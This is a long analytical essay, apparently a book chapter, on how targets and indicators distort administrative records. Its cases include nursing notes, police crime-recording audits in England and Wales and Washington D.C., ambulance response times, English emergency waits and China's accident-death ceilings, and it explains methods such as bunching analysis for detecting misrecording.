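Staff who cannot work from the official record keep another one. Ngin (1994), in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, observed nurses at three American university hospitals and held group discussions with them. The nurses spent much of their time writing health assessments, care plans and progress notes for the patient's permanent file. They told her that they wrote these mainly to satisfy regulators and the law. To look after patients they relied on the Kardex, a folder with an index card for each patient, where they noted, for example, that a man was hard of hearing or tended to pull at his drip. Each nurse also carried a worksheet, which she used to brief the next shift and then threw away.

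Nurses seldom put the Kardex cards they work from in the permanent file. A researcher who opens that file later will therefore find the care plan but usually not the cards. Some experienced nurses said the care plan added little to what they already knew.

A care plan is a legal document, so a nurse who wants to remove an instruction has to draw a line through it and leave it legible, but she writes on the Kardex in pencil and erases whatever no longer applies. The rule against erasing makes the care plan more useful as evidence in court, but less useful for checking what the patient currently needs.

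Fear of blame also affects what nurses put in writing. Doctors often gave orders by telephone and signed them only after the patient had gone home, and some nurses knew of doctors who denied giving orders that turned out badly. Nurses in some units therefore accepted only written orders. This made the record more complete, which both worried nurses and researchers had reason to want.

Coders at the British practice kept their own cards with reminders about codes. They thought that the doctors' summaries of patients' histories were less thorough than theirs, so they and their manager chose a different code to mark the doctors' summaries in the official record. Everyone in the office understood what the code meant, but that meaning would be lost when a patient moved to another practice.

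Staff find errors in the official record when they have to use it, and informal notes weaken this check. At the welfare office, Zimmerman found that caseworkers routinely caught receptionists' errors because they needed the receptionists' paperwork for the next step. Nurses who work from the Kardex may be less likely to notice an error in the care plan, because it may not affect their work. The most reliable entries in any official file should therefore be the ones that staff will soon need. Comparing error rates between entries that staff use and entries that they only file could test this.

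### Records that change the work

Desrosières uses "retroaction" for the effect of an indicator on the people it describes. Individual records can have a similar effect before anyone compiles them into an indicator. *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (Berg and Bowker, 1996), which draws on months that Berg spent on Dutch hospital wards, describes a cancer patient's chart that has a space for his temperature every eight hours, so nurses take it every eight hours. A peak on the chart prompts doctors to give an antibiotic, and they then watch the chart to see if the drug has worked. Even if every measurement is correct, the form has helped determine when staff look at the patient and what they do to him afterwards.

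Counting gives staff further reasons to change how they work. The welfare office Zimmerman studied used the number of signed applications to work out how many staff it needed. Supervisors discouraged caseworkers from cancelling applications, even where the procedures allowed it, so that the reports would show as much work as possible.

Peter Blau found a more damaging response at an American state employment agency, which he studied for *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). Interviewers were supposed to put employers' vacancies in a shared file so that any interviewer could fill them. Once managers judged interviewers by their placement figures, some held promising vacancies back for their own clients. Blau compared two sections of the agency and found more hoarding in the one whose supervisor relied more heavily on the figures. Within that section, the most competitive interviewers made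 the most placements, but the section as a whole was less productive than the other.

The placements were real, so an auditor who checked them would have found nothing wrong. But the vacancy file was missing jobs that colleagues could have filled. The multitask model leaves out this harm because its single worker has no colleagues to hide vacancies from. The comparison between the two sections is only suggestive. Interviewers in the more cooperative section also had more secure jobs and a stronger shared idea of how to do them, and with only two sections Blau could not separate these influences from the supervisor's use of figures.

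*Approcher les données de gestion au moyen de la sociologie historique* (Pillon, 2018) describes how indicators routinely shape work at the French employment service, Pôle emploi. It draws on research that included interviews at every level from local offices to the labour ministry. Local managers divide advisers' days into blocks of activity, each tied to an indicator they want to improve. Advisers usually keep some control over their timetable, but when an indicator turns red, managers rearrange the work to improve the figure. In areas with few jobs, they do this all year.

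The figures also influence how staff record their work. At team meetings, advisers hear the previous week's results and discuss how to code what they do so that it produces the best figures. Pillon describes some of these discussions as fairly calm and says that the practice is not faking, though he does not claim that it is methodologically pure. An adviser who could fairly record an interview as either of two services enters nothing false by picking the one that scores better. But if the whole team starts doing this in March, that month's figures will show a change in service that never took place. Pillon does not estimate how much such choices change the totals. He says the influence is deliberate, since managers want indicators to shape what staff do.

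### What a handful of offices can show

All of these places faced outside pressure. The welfare office could lose funds, the British practices earned about 30% of their income through the payment scheme, and the American hospitals answered to regulators and courts. The claim that records become distorted without targets therefore has to rest on particular entries. The doctor who left osteoarthritis uncoded wanted to avoid crowding the screen, and that diagnosis mattered much less to the payment scheme than diabetes did. Fear of a lawsuit is a real incentive, but a nurse who protects herself against a complaint about one patient gains nothing from a higher or lower hospital total.

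These studies also cannot show how common such habits are, because fieldworkers study places that will let them in, not a random sample. Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh gained access through doctors who worked at the practices, and then concentrated on the one that was keener on technology because they expected to learn more there. They say they cannot generalise about the details of coding elsewhere. If researchers had picked five offices at random from thousands and found the same habit in all five, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 55% of offices had it.

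Staff may also behave differently in front of a visitor. Zimmerman thought his presence might have helped the unemployed father, who got a second chance to prove he was looking for work. Several times he learned that administrators had changed their conduct to suit what they thought were his views, and had changed it back when he left.

Even a fieldworker who sees an entry being made may not know whether it is true. Zimmerman could not establish the age of the man without a birth certificate. The Chicago Fire was in 1871, so a man whose certificate burned in it would have been over 90 when Zimmerman did his research. Either the story was wrong or the applicant had qualified for decades. Measuring the error would have required better evidence than the office had, for enough cases to calculate a rate.

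All of these studies predate software that drafts a clinician's notes from a recording of the consultation. Such software makes notes quicker to write, so it could fill many of the gaps that come from lack of time. But it does not reassure a clinician who worries about a hostile reader, and she can still delete a frank sentence before she signs.

Records can differ from what happened even when there is no target, which makes it harder to blame a target for the errors found after it is set. Suppose an auditor listens to the complaints desk's calls and finds that staff logged 20% of complaints as something else. If staff had already been mislogging 15% before management set the target, the target accounts for at most a quarter of the errors, unless something else had made staff more careful in the meantime.

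## Audits and inquiries into police crime records

When someone reports a crime, the police keep a note of the call as well as any crime record they go on to make. In England and Wales, the official inspector of police forces, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, checks these records against the notes of calls.

When someone phones the police to report a smashed car window, the call handler opens a log, and the force later decides whether to create a crime record. To audit these decisions, an inspector samples the logs and works out which crimes the force should have recorded under the Home Office Counting Rules, the national recording rules. She then searches the force's crime system for them and counts each missing record as an error. The force's *crime-recording accuracy* is the percentage of the crimes it should have recorded that it did record. The audit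 misses crimes that nobody reported.

### Targets and missing crimes in England and Wales

During the 2000s the British government set national targets for cutting crime and judged progress partly by police forces' own records. It dropped the last of these targets in 2010, but many forces went on setting their own. In late 2013 the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee began hearing evidence, some of it from a serving London constable, that officers were keeping crimes out of the figures. The statistics regulator withdrew the figures' National Statistics status in January 2014. In its report that April, the committee blamed numerical targets for giving officers a reason to misrecord crimes.

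Witnesses can establish that misrecording happens, but they can't reliably say how often. Inspections measured the rate. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), inspectors estimated that national recording accuracy in 2014 was 80.5% (±2 percentage points) for all crimes except fraud, so nearly one in five reported crimes was missing from the records. By the end of the 2021–22 inspections, accuracy had risen to 92.4% (±0.3 percentage points).

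The 2014 figure includes crimes that officers failed to record because they were busy or did not know the rules, so it does not measure the effect of targets alone. A decade later, the Office for Statistics Regulation still found that staff within the same force interpreted the Counting Rules differently, often because they did not understand offences such as domestic abuse. Nobody had measured accuracy in the same way before the targets were introduced, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

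It is also hard to say what caused the improvement. All nine forces the regulator spoke to said the inspections had been instrumental. That is plausible, and the forces had little reason to flatter an inspectorate that can embarrass them. But forces also trained their staff, and some moved crime recording from front-line officers to central units. The inspectorate has covered every force since 2014, so there are no uninspected forces to compare them with.

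### How better recording looks like more crime

Anyone who reads the recorded totals without knowing that recording accuracy changed will get the trend wrong. If the public reports 10,000 crimes in both years, the police record 8,050 at 80.5% accuracy and 9,240 at 92.4%. Recorded crime rises by 14.8% although reported crime has not changed. Allowing for the margins of error in the two accuracy figures, the false rise is between 12% and 18%.

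A real fall can disappear in the same way:

| Real change in reported crime | Crimes reported in the second year | Crimes recorded in the second year | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 9,240 | +14.8% |
| Down 10% | 9,000 | 8,316 | +3.3% |
| Down 20% | 8,000 | 7,392 | −8.2% |

If a police force cleaned up its records, reported crime would have to fall by almost 13% to keep the recorded total from rising. A police chief who cleaned up the records while achieving a 10% fall would have to explain to the local paper why recorded crime had risen.

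Individual forces differ from these national averages. Of the 23 forces inspected in 2021–22, 17 scored above 90%. If one force records 96% of its crimes and its neighbour 85%, the first appears to have 13% more crime even when the true levels are equal. League tables of forces therefore penalise good recording. Frankel and Kartik describe this problem of unequal distortion, although here the difference may come from diligence rather than gaming.

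Changes to the recording rule have a similar effect even when every officer follows it. From 2017, when a case involved harassment, stalking or controlling behaviour alongside another crime, forces had to record both. The Home Office reversed this in 2023. A hypothetical force with 100 cases of stalking accompanied by an assault would have recorded 200 crimes under the 2017 rule and 100 after the reversal. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that forces thought the change was sensible and welcomed it, but some people worried that it would make patterns of domestic abuse harder to see.

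The Home Office asks forces each quarter to confirm their crime totals, but the totals don't show whether officers classified each crime correctly. Only the inspectorate checks that, and between its visits, nobody outside most forces knows how accurate their records are. The regulator wants the Home Office to find out how forces check their own data, using the regulator's quality-assurance framework for administrative data.

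When the regulator published its review in May 2024, the police figures had still not regained accreditation, the successor to National Statistics status. The regulator said it had more confidence in the underlying data than before, and described the review as a first step towards reconsidering the figures for accreditation. It also warned that for many types of crime the figures are a better guide to police activity than to trends in crime.

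### Recording too much

The accuracy score is itself an indicator, and a low score has consequences for a force. Several people the regulator interviewed, including some in police forces and in the inspectorate (HMICFRS), described an attitude of "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". The registrars who decide whether a force may cancel a crime record had also become reluctant to allow it. The inspectorate estimated that several forces were over-recording crime in some way.

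This is partly because accuracy is defined as the share of reported crimes that a force records, so a force loses nothing by also recording events that were not crimes. Suppose a force receives 12,000 reports, of which 10,000 describe crimes under the rules. If it records 9,240 of the crimes and none of the other reports, it scores 92.4%. If it records all 12,000 reports out of caution, it scores 100% but overstates crime by a fifth.

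That is an extreme case, and the regulator doesn't estimate how many extra crimes are in the national figures. If forces added just 100 crimes to the 9,240 in the earlier example, having added none in 2014, the false rise would grow from 14.8% to 16%. The inspections may well have removed much more error than they caused. But forces went from having a reason to record too few crimes to having a reason to record too many, which pushed the trend upwards.

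### Washington's daily crime report

The police department in Washington, D.C., publishes a daily crime report that counts nine categories of felony, including homicide, robbery, burglary and assault with a dangerous weapon. Under Pamela Smith, who announced her resignation as police chief in December 2025, the commanders of the city's seven police districts had to account for these numbers at five briefings a week, two in person and three by video. Earlier chiefs held these briefings once a week.

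These details come from *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff, based on interviews with eight commanders, one of them suspended. The inquiry had a political purpose as well as an administrative one. In August 2025 President Trump had declared a crime emergency in the city and taken temporary control of its police while police figures showed crime falling, and his decision was easier to defend if those figures were false.

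One commander told the committee about a spree of about 13 robberies in the district within roughly a day. The chief called the commander up first at the next briefing and asked how this could have happened. "I literally was, like, I swear I did not commit them," the commander said. A colleague recalled the chief saying she would bring in somebody else if this commander could not control crime in the district. The same commander said yes when asked whether the chief was angrier about offences in the daily report than about others.

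The city's council had recently created several offences that fall between serious and minor crimes, and the daily report leaves them out. One is endangerment with a firearm, which covers recklessly firing a gun without hitting anybody. A commander, identified by the House Oversight Committee Majority Staff as Commander A, described reporting a shooting with no injuries as an assault with a dangerous weapon. An executive assistant chief sent word back that it was an endangerment. Commander A asked whether this was a question or an instruction, and then entered it as an endangerment.

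The senior officer may have been right. According to Washington Hispanic's *D.C. reporta menos homicidios, pero suben 44% los ataques con armas* (2026), the department's training material allows officers to classify a shot that misses as assault with a dangerous weapon, depending on the circumstances. The episode is suspicious because, by Commander A's account, the senior officer knew only what the commander had just told him, and because the chief required these conversations before anyone classified the crime.

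Commander B described a clearer case. Residents reported coming home to find the door open and the television gone from the wall, which is a burglary. Officers had recorded these burglaries as unlawful entry and theft. Both labels were technically true, but using them lowered the burglary count. The daily report also counts thefts, so some of these incidents may have stayed in the total under a different category.

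### Two accounts of the same interviews

Five days later the committee's Democrats published their own report on the interviews. The House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff, in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), concluded that nobody had directed commanders to manipulate the data intentionally. Four of the commanders appear in both reports on related points:

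| Commander | As quoted or cited by the majority staff | As quoted by the Democratic staff |
|---|---|---|
| A | Felt constant pressure to use offences that the daily report leaves out | Crime is well below its 2023 level, and changes of classification are often routine |
| B | Found burglaries entered as unlawful entry and theft | Hiding crime would cost the district officers |
| D | Officers fear a transfer if the numbers go up | Had not experienced pressure to downgrade crimes |
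| F | The new offences do not appear in the daily report | Had felt no indirect pressure to use the new offences more |

Most of this evidence is consistent. A commander can fear a transfer without anyone asking for a false entry, and crime can fall while some officers relabel burglaries. The conflict is between Commander A, who felt pressure to reclassify crimes, and Commanders D and F, who did not, but all three may have been telling the truth because they ran different districts.

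The Democratic and Republican staffs both claimed more than their quotations support. The Democrats wrote that commanders "consistently" denied feeling pressure to downgrade crimes, which is untrue of Commander A. The Republicans wrote that instructions were given on numerous occasions, but the examples they quoted came from Commanders A and B. Other commanders confirmed only that the daily report leaves out the new offences, which nobody disputes. When the Democrats published their report, the Republican majority had not released the full transcripts, so readers could not check what either side had cut.

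Commander B's remark about losing officers is the best argument in the Democratic report. The department sends patrols where its records show crime, so a commander who hides burglaries also loses officers who could prevent them. This gives commanders some reason to record crime accurately, but one who faces the chief the next morning may care more about the figures for that meeting than about the next month's patrols.

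Commanders C and D also disputed that the new offences had diverted crimes from the counted ones. D thought the police would previously have classed most endangerments as unlawful discharge of a firearm, a lesser offence. If so, the new category made the recorded offences more serious. Neither staff tested this by checking how officers had classified shootings before the change.

Federal prosecutors examined the crime reports themselves. According to the House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff, a leaked draft from the US Attorney's office listed six misclassified endangerment reports, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten aggravated assault reports that should have been. These figures come from a footnote by one party's staff that does not state how many reports prosecutors examined, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The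 US Attorney, Jeanine Pirro, announced in December 2025 that the police had misclassified a significant number of reports and made crime look lower than it was, but she brought no criminal charges.

### The Inspector General's inspection

That same month, the mayor asked the city's Inspector General to look into the allegations. Others were already investigating particular incidents, so the Inspector General's staff examined the department's safeguards against misrecording. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 people, ride-alongs with patrols, and a review of policies and records from 2015 to 2025.

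Until about 2013, examiners in the department's Staff Review Unit checked that the offence recorded in a crime report matched the events described. They worked outside the patrol chain of command and could send a report back. The department closed the unit when it moved to a new records system and did not replace it. District commanders and their supervisors took over the checking, so the people who answered for the crime figures also became the last to review them. A 2012 order continued to assign duties to the unit long after it closed.

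Authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval, and the system did not notify the officer who had written the report or that officer's supervisor. The system logged who made each edit, but no unit routinely read the logs, so a supervisor who wrongly changed a burglary to an unlawful entry could have gone unnoticed. Staff needed to be able to edit approved reports so that they could correct them for the FBI.

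The inspectors also describe a case from August 2025 in which a police supervisor, thinking that three calls concerned a single event, told a dispatcher to put them under one number. The dispatcher questioned the instruction, and the police recorded three burglaries. Otherwise, the supervisor's honest mistake would have left two burglaries out of the count. Staff said such cases were uncommon.

The inspectors sampled only reports that supervisors had rejected, 107 in all. Supervisors had sent back 66 of them, or 62%, because the narrative was blank or inadequate or other required information was missing, and had given no reason for 13. The software had therefore let unfinished reports through to supervisors, but the sample can't be used to estimate how many of the department's reports were wrong, because it leaves out every report that a supervisor accepted.

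The D.C. Office of the Inspector General did not set out to judge the accuracy of particular incidents or of the published figures, and it made no finding about intent. WTOP News' *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026) is therefore easy to misread when it sums up the inspection as finding "no evidence of intentional manipulation". Staff told the inspectors about supervisors who had influenced classifications to fit the crime trends they expected or wanted, and said they had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously. This partly supports Commander A's account, although the inspectors do not say how many people told them this, or whether any of the 30 were among the eight commanders.

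The police department accepted all five of the Inspector General's recommendations and began setting up a new review branch. It declined to compare calls from the public with the resulting crime reports, arguing that call operators do not know the city's criminal code and that officers at the scene often reach a different conclusion. The Inspector General replied that the comparison was meant to find incidents that had gone missing or been improperly changed, and asked the department to reconsider.

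The Inspector General's argument is stronger. Inspectors in England and Wales make the same kind of comparison, and they apply the recording rule to the call themselves, so they don't have to assume that the call handler's first impression was correct. Their method produced the 80.5% and 92.4% figures. Washington has no such figure for any year, and reviewing only the reports that officers file will not reveal the ones they never wrote. The new branch will also be in the chief's executive office, which separates it from the district commanders but still has it answering to the person whom the mayor and the public hold responsible for the city's crime figures.

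### Disciplinary cases

In May 2026 the department moved to discipline senior officers, several over the crime figures. Gathright and Davies reported in *Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe* that two assistant chiefs were among those facing dismissal or other penalties, though at least one of the two was on leave over an unrelated matter. One former district commander, on leave since 2025 over alleged manipulation, has denied wrongdoing, according to Police1's *Multiple D.C. police leaders face termination amid crime data probe, report says*. WTOP News reported that by late July, 11 of 13 officers were on leave and two had "separated" from the department. Officers can contest their penalties, and some cases may take years.

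A lawyer for one captain told Gathright and Davies that the investigation was catching managers who had changed reports only to correct misclassifications. The edit logs record who changed a report and when, but not whether the change was right. To judge that, someone has to read the report's narrative, preferably without knowing the old or new classification.

The pattern of changes would also help test the captain's defence that supervisors were correcting honest mistakes. If they were, they should have moved some reports up to more serious offences as well as down. Downward changes might still be more common, since officers sometimes find video showing that a crime was less serious than the victim first said. But that should apply just as much to changes between two offences that both count in the daily report. The defence would be harder to believe if supervisors mostly made changes that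 took a crime out of the report, and did so more often after the briefings became daily.

### Telling a real fall from misrecording

None of these inquiries establishes how much of the recorded fall in Washington's crime was real. Estimating that requires measures that police classifications cannot easily affect.

Homicide is the usual check on recorded crime trends because a killing is difficult to relabel as a minor offence and a medical examiner also examines the body. The count still depends on the rules used. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General notes that for 2025 the city's police counted 126 homicides and the FBI's system counted 116, and that both were correct under their own rules. This kind of difference cannot create a large trend if the rules stay the same.

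In 2026 homicides in Washington fell while assaults rose. Washington Hispanic reported that police had recorded 57 homicides by 22 July, down from 92 in the same period of 2025. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap this wide would occur by chance in only about one in 200 such comparisons. The Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, reported that homicide fell by 18% across 30 American cities in the first half of the year (WTOP News, *Homicide rates in DC likely dropping to historic lows*, 2026). Police in cities such as Denver and Chicago would gain nothing by improving Washington's figures, so the wider decline supports the view that the fall in Washington was real.

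Meanwhile, recorded assaults with a dangerous weapon rose from 486 to 699, and the police figures do not show why. One explanation is that officers had stopped downgrading them. By then the police had been under investigation for almost a year, had given officers compulsory training in classification, and had restricted who could edit reports. If the entire rise came from better recording, and the true number of assaults had not changed, the police must have missed at least 213 of 699 assaults in early 2025, or 30%. That is much more than the ten cases in the prosecutors' draft suggest, so some of the increase is probably real, unless the prosecutors looked at only a small sample.

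By 2 December the rise in these assaults had narrowed from 44% to 36%, according to International Business Times UK's *'We Haven't Had a Murder in a Long Time'* (2026). The increase in the later months must therefore have been below 36%. This is consistent with better recording, because the police already knew by the autumn of 2025 that Congress and prosecutors were looking at their figures, and the later months are compared with that more careful period. It is also consistent with a real increase that was fading. Homicides stood at 90, down from 121 a year earlier, but the whole fall came before late July. After 22 July the police recorded 33 homicides, compared with 29 in the same months of 2025.

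A better test would use the offences that the daily report omits. If officers had been recording assaults as endangerments, endangerments should have fallen by about as many as assaults rose. If both rose, the city probably had more violence.

Hospital records offer another check, because emergency departments are not held responsible for the crime rate. If the police record fewer shootings while hospitals treat as many gunshot wounds as before, something is wrong with the police records. But hospital records cannot check the disputed category of endangerment, which consists of shots that hit nobody. Gunshot sensors might detect these shots where the city has installed any. The House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff cited both kinds of data as evidence of a real fall, but gave no figures from either.

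They also cited FBI data, but these are only partly independent because the city's police supply most of them from their own reports. The FBI applies its own definitions, so it might still count an assault that the daily report leaves out, but not one that no officer wrote up.

A household survey can find crimes that never reached the police. The Office for Statistics Regulation considers the Crime Survey for England and Wales the best source on long-term trends in the crimes it covers. But the survey has had trouble getting people to respond, and by 2024 it, like the police records, lacked accreditation. A 2023 comparison found that the survey and the police records had diverged, for unclear reasons. More accurate police recording could explain part of such a gap, and over-recording could add to it.

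The Democrats cited nothing similar for Washington. Their survey was a newspaper poll of 604 residents about the federal takeover. If 2% of residents had been robbed in a year, such a poll would include about 12 victims, and a 20% fall in robbery would reduce that to about ten, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Crime can easily fall and be hidden at the same time, though the two parties mostly argued as if only one could have happened. Suppose a city has 1,000 serious assaults in a year and its police record 950 of them as serious assaults. The next year there are 800, and under pressure from the chief the police record only 640 correctly. The published figure has fallen by 33%, while assaults have fallen by 20%. A commander would be right to say that the streets are safer, even though a prosecutor who reads the second year's files will find 160 assaults missing from the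 count.

If homicides and gunshot wounds had also fallen by about 20%, an analyst could reasonably take that as a rough estimate of the real improvement and attribute the rest to how crimes were recorded. The estimate would be wrong if assaults had become more or less deadly, and it would not cover burglary.

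## Statistical signs of distortion in hospital, school and safety data

An analyst can find signs of distortion in the figures themselves, without reading case files or questioning witnesses. Response times might cluster just inside a target, or a rate might drop in the same month that a form changed. Checking for such patterns takes little effort and can cover millions of records. But almost every suspicious pattern could also have an innocent cause, so most of the work is determining which patterns reflect distortion.

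### Ambulances at eight minutes

From 2002 to 2005 the government gave each English ambulance service a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating depended heavily on whether the service reached 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Officials publicly named services with no stars as failing, and the chief executives of those services risked losing their jobs. The number of services reported to have met the target rose from three in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05.

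*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares ambulance services with two patterns of response times. In the first, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times get longer, with no spike at the eight-minute target. In the second, the number spikes at eight minutes and then drops suddenly.

To work out how many calls are in the wrong place, an analyst has to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the target. She fits a line or curve to the values well away from the threshold, where staff have little reason to alter anything, and extends it across the gap. The *bunching method* then counts how far the recorded values near the threshold depart from that curve. In an invented service, the figures might look like this:

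| Response time (minutes) | Calls recorded | Calls expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 1,150 | 1,000 | +150 |
| 8–9 | 750 | 900 | −150 |
| 9–10 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 10–11 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The counts in the four outer bands lie on a straight line, which predicts 1,000 and 900 calls for the two middle bands. The log has 150 more calls than predicted on one side of the threshold and 150 fewer on the other, so it looks as if 150 calls have moved across. If the service took 15,000 such calls in the year, this shift raised its score from 70% to 71%. As at the complaints desk, the pattern alone does not show whether staff altered the records or worked faster.

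*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how the health inspectorate tested the real data on response times, in an analysis that Hamblin carried out. Where a service had a clear break at eight minutes, the inspectorate fitted a regression line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the services where it judged the break significant, the recorded number fell outside the range that should contain 95% of such results.

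This version of the test could exaggerate the number of missing calls. If clerks had moved calls into the last few seconds before eight minutes, those calls helped to determine the line and would have tilted it upwards, making the next minute look emptier than it was. The test would still be unlikely to show a sharp break where there was none.

The inspectorate concluded that around a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times by hand. It estimated that these corrections had improved a service's reported performance by at most 6%, while some services had improved by up to 20% since 1999. The corrections therefore could not explain most of the gain in those services. In Wales and Scotland, which had no star ratings, ambulances reached fewer than 60% of category A calls within eight minutes.

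One service had spikes at eight minutes and at all the other whole minutes because staff had entered many of the times by hand and rounded them to the nearest minute. Rounding can matter more than cheating. In the invented service, about 460 calls took between 8 and 8½ minutes. If staff rounded a third of them down to 8, roughly 150 calls would meet the eight-minute threshold without anyone intending it. An analyst should therefore check for spikes at seven and nine minutes before accusing anyone of cheating because of a spike at eight.

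Later audits supported the inspectorate's suspicions about at least one service, Wiltshire, which it had identified as one of the worst offenders. Auditors found that between April 2005 and July 2006, control-room staff there had manually changed the response times of nearly 600 category A calls. By then the service had changed its leadership at least twice.

Staff at many services also alleged that controllers downgraded calls that an ambulance had reached late. Downgrading would remove these calls from the category A log, leaving a gap after eight minutes but no matching excess before it. The inspectorate found hard evidence of the practice only once. However, services had great freedom to define category A. The category covered fewer than 10% of emergency calls at some services and more than half at others, a range too wide for differences between patients to explain.

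### Emergency waits at four hours

In December 2004, the government began requiring English emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the target to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who had stayed longer than four hours, more than double the average payment for treating a patient.

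*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examines 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. It reports a very large spike in patients leaving just before the four-hour mark. Data from a major American hospital have no such spike.

They grouped the waits into ten-minute bands and fitted a flexible curve to all of them except those between 180 and 400 minutes. They chose the lower limit by eye, as the point where the distribution begins to change sharply, and adjusted the upper limit until the excess of patients before four hours equalled the shortage afterwards. Comparing the curve with the recorded waits suggests that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients in this range. Patients whom the target moved from after the four-hour threshold to before it left 59 minutes sooner on average.

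All this assumes that the recorded times are accurate. Gruber and his co-authors tested this by checking the last digit of each wait. Each digit should appear about equally often in genuine times, whereas people who invent times tend to favour some digits. By this test, staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. They also note that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If these hospitals had been willing to falsify times, they would presumably have falsified enough to meet the target and avoid the fine.

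A further argument is that admissions to the wards also jump just before four hours. This proves little on its own, because patients who stay longest in an emergency department tend to be the sickest. If clerks recorded five-hour waits as 3:59, the 3:59 group would contain more people who needed a bed.

Gruber and his co-authors deal with this by separating a *composition effect* from a *distortion effect*. Suppose that 70% of the patients who leave shortly before four hours would have left then anyway, and that doctors would admit 30% of them. The other 30% would have stayed longer without the target, and doctors would admit half of those. The expected admission rate for the whole group is

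0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%

If the hospital actually admits 41%, the extra five points are the distortion effect. These admissions would not have happened without the target, and relabelled times cannot account for them.

In the study, distortion from the time target raised the admission rate by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. Doctors also ordered slightly more tests. The extra admissions did not measurably lengthen hospital stays or add procedures, which suggests that hospitals admitted some patients mainly to meet the target. These admissions increased government spending on inpatient care by about 5%.

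But the same calculation shows that 14% fewer of the affected patients died within 30 days, or about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The difference shrinks to 3% after a year. The version published in an economics journal (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) gives the same figures for waits and 30-day deaths. A spike at a threshold therefore proves neither harm nor false entries. In this case the evidence suggests that staff did work faster, sometimes by admitting people who did not need a bed, and that patients benefited.

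Two comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, explain the fall in deaths. The first was across 36 groups of diagnoses. The target cut waits most for the most severe conditions but did not raise admissions more for them, and deaths fell most in those same groups. The second was between days when the wards were crowded and days when they were not. Crowding made a large difference to the number of extra admissions but little to the fall in deaths. Both results are correlations between groups that differ in other ways, and a VoxEU column about the study describes this part of the evidence as not causal.

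The mortality result also depends on which patients staff hurried. If they had picked healthier people, deaths among those who left before four hours would have been lower for that reason alone. The researchers tested this with facts about patients that doctors cannot change, such as age. If staff picked patients more or less at random, the average age of those who left just before four hours should match the age that the composition effect predicts. It did, as did the share who had arrived by ambulance. Sex and past illness did not quite match. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was.

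The other main assumption is that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. It would fail if doctors had neglected quick cases to deal with people close to the four-hour limit. To check, Gruber and his co-authors looked at what happened to new arrivals when several patients had already been waiting for almost four hours. New arrivals likely to need more than three hours waited noticeably longer. Those likely to leave sooner were no more affected by patients near the limit than by others in the queue. So doctors did take time from some patients to meet the target for others, but apparently only from those likely to stay more than three hours, which the method allows for.

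The estimate also covers only part of the policy's effect. It compares the departments as they were with how they would have performed if the threshold had disappeared overnight and their staff and computers had stayed the same. Hospitals had hired people and bought tracking systems because of the target, and the study does not measure what those changes achieved.

### China's death ceilings

Some targets apply to a total rather than to each ambulance call or hospital patient, so the analyst has to look at how the totals are distributed. In 2004 China gave each province ceilings for deaths in different kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found a sharp discontinuity in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category, with far more totals just below it than just above.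 They interpreted this as a sign of manipulation.

This interpretation rests on the role of chance in accidents. If a province has a ceiling of 100 deaths and its roads and mines cause an average of 100 a year, it should record 101 deaths almost exactly as often as 100, provided the accidents are independent. Safer mines would shift the whole distribution towards lower numbers, but they would not produce a sharp drop in frequency between two neighbouring numbers.

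Officials can watch the total grow, however, and might shut the mines in December when it gets close to the limit. This would briefly make the mines safer and could produce some discontinuity, but it is unlikely to produce a steep one. A province that reaches 100 deaths with two weeks left can expect about four more. If a crackdown halves the risk, it can still expect two, and the chance of having none is only about 14%. Officials who can leave a death out, or date it to January, can stay within the limit without relying on chance.

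The size of a discontinuity is also a poor guide to how many deaths went unreported. With a ceiling of 100, officials in a province with 104 deaths need to leave out only four, while those in a province with 150 may give up on meeting the ceiling and report them all. If most provinces were well under their ceilings, even widespread willingness to hide deaths would affect few records.

Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that extended safety incentives to municipal officials. They suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. Mayors may have made workplaces safer, which a provincial governor cannot easily do directly. Alternatively, the people who first hear of a death may have gained a reason not to report it. Either would lower the reported total, and distinguishing between them would require a source outside this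 chain of officials, such as hospital records or a household survey.

### A longer form for American hospitals

A trend can also change because the form used to record the data has changed. The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 set up a programme to penalise American hospitals if too many patients returned within 30 days of discharge, initially covering heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Penalties started in October 2012 at up to 1% of a hospital's payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and later rose to 3%. Readmission rates fell, mostly between the law's passage and the first penalties, and several studies attributed the fall to the programme.

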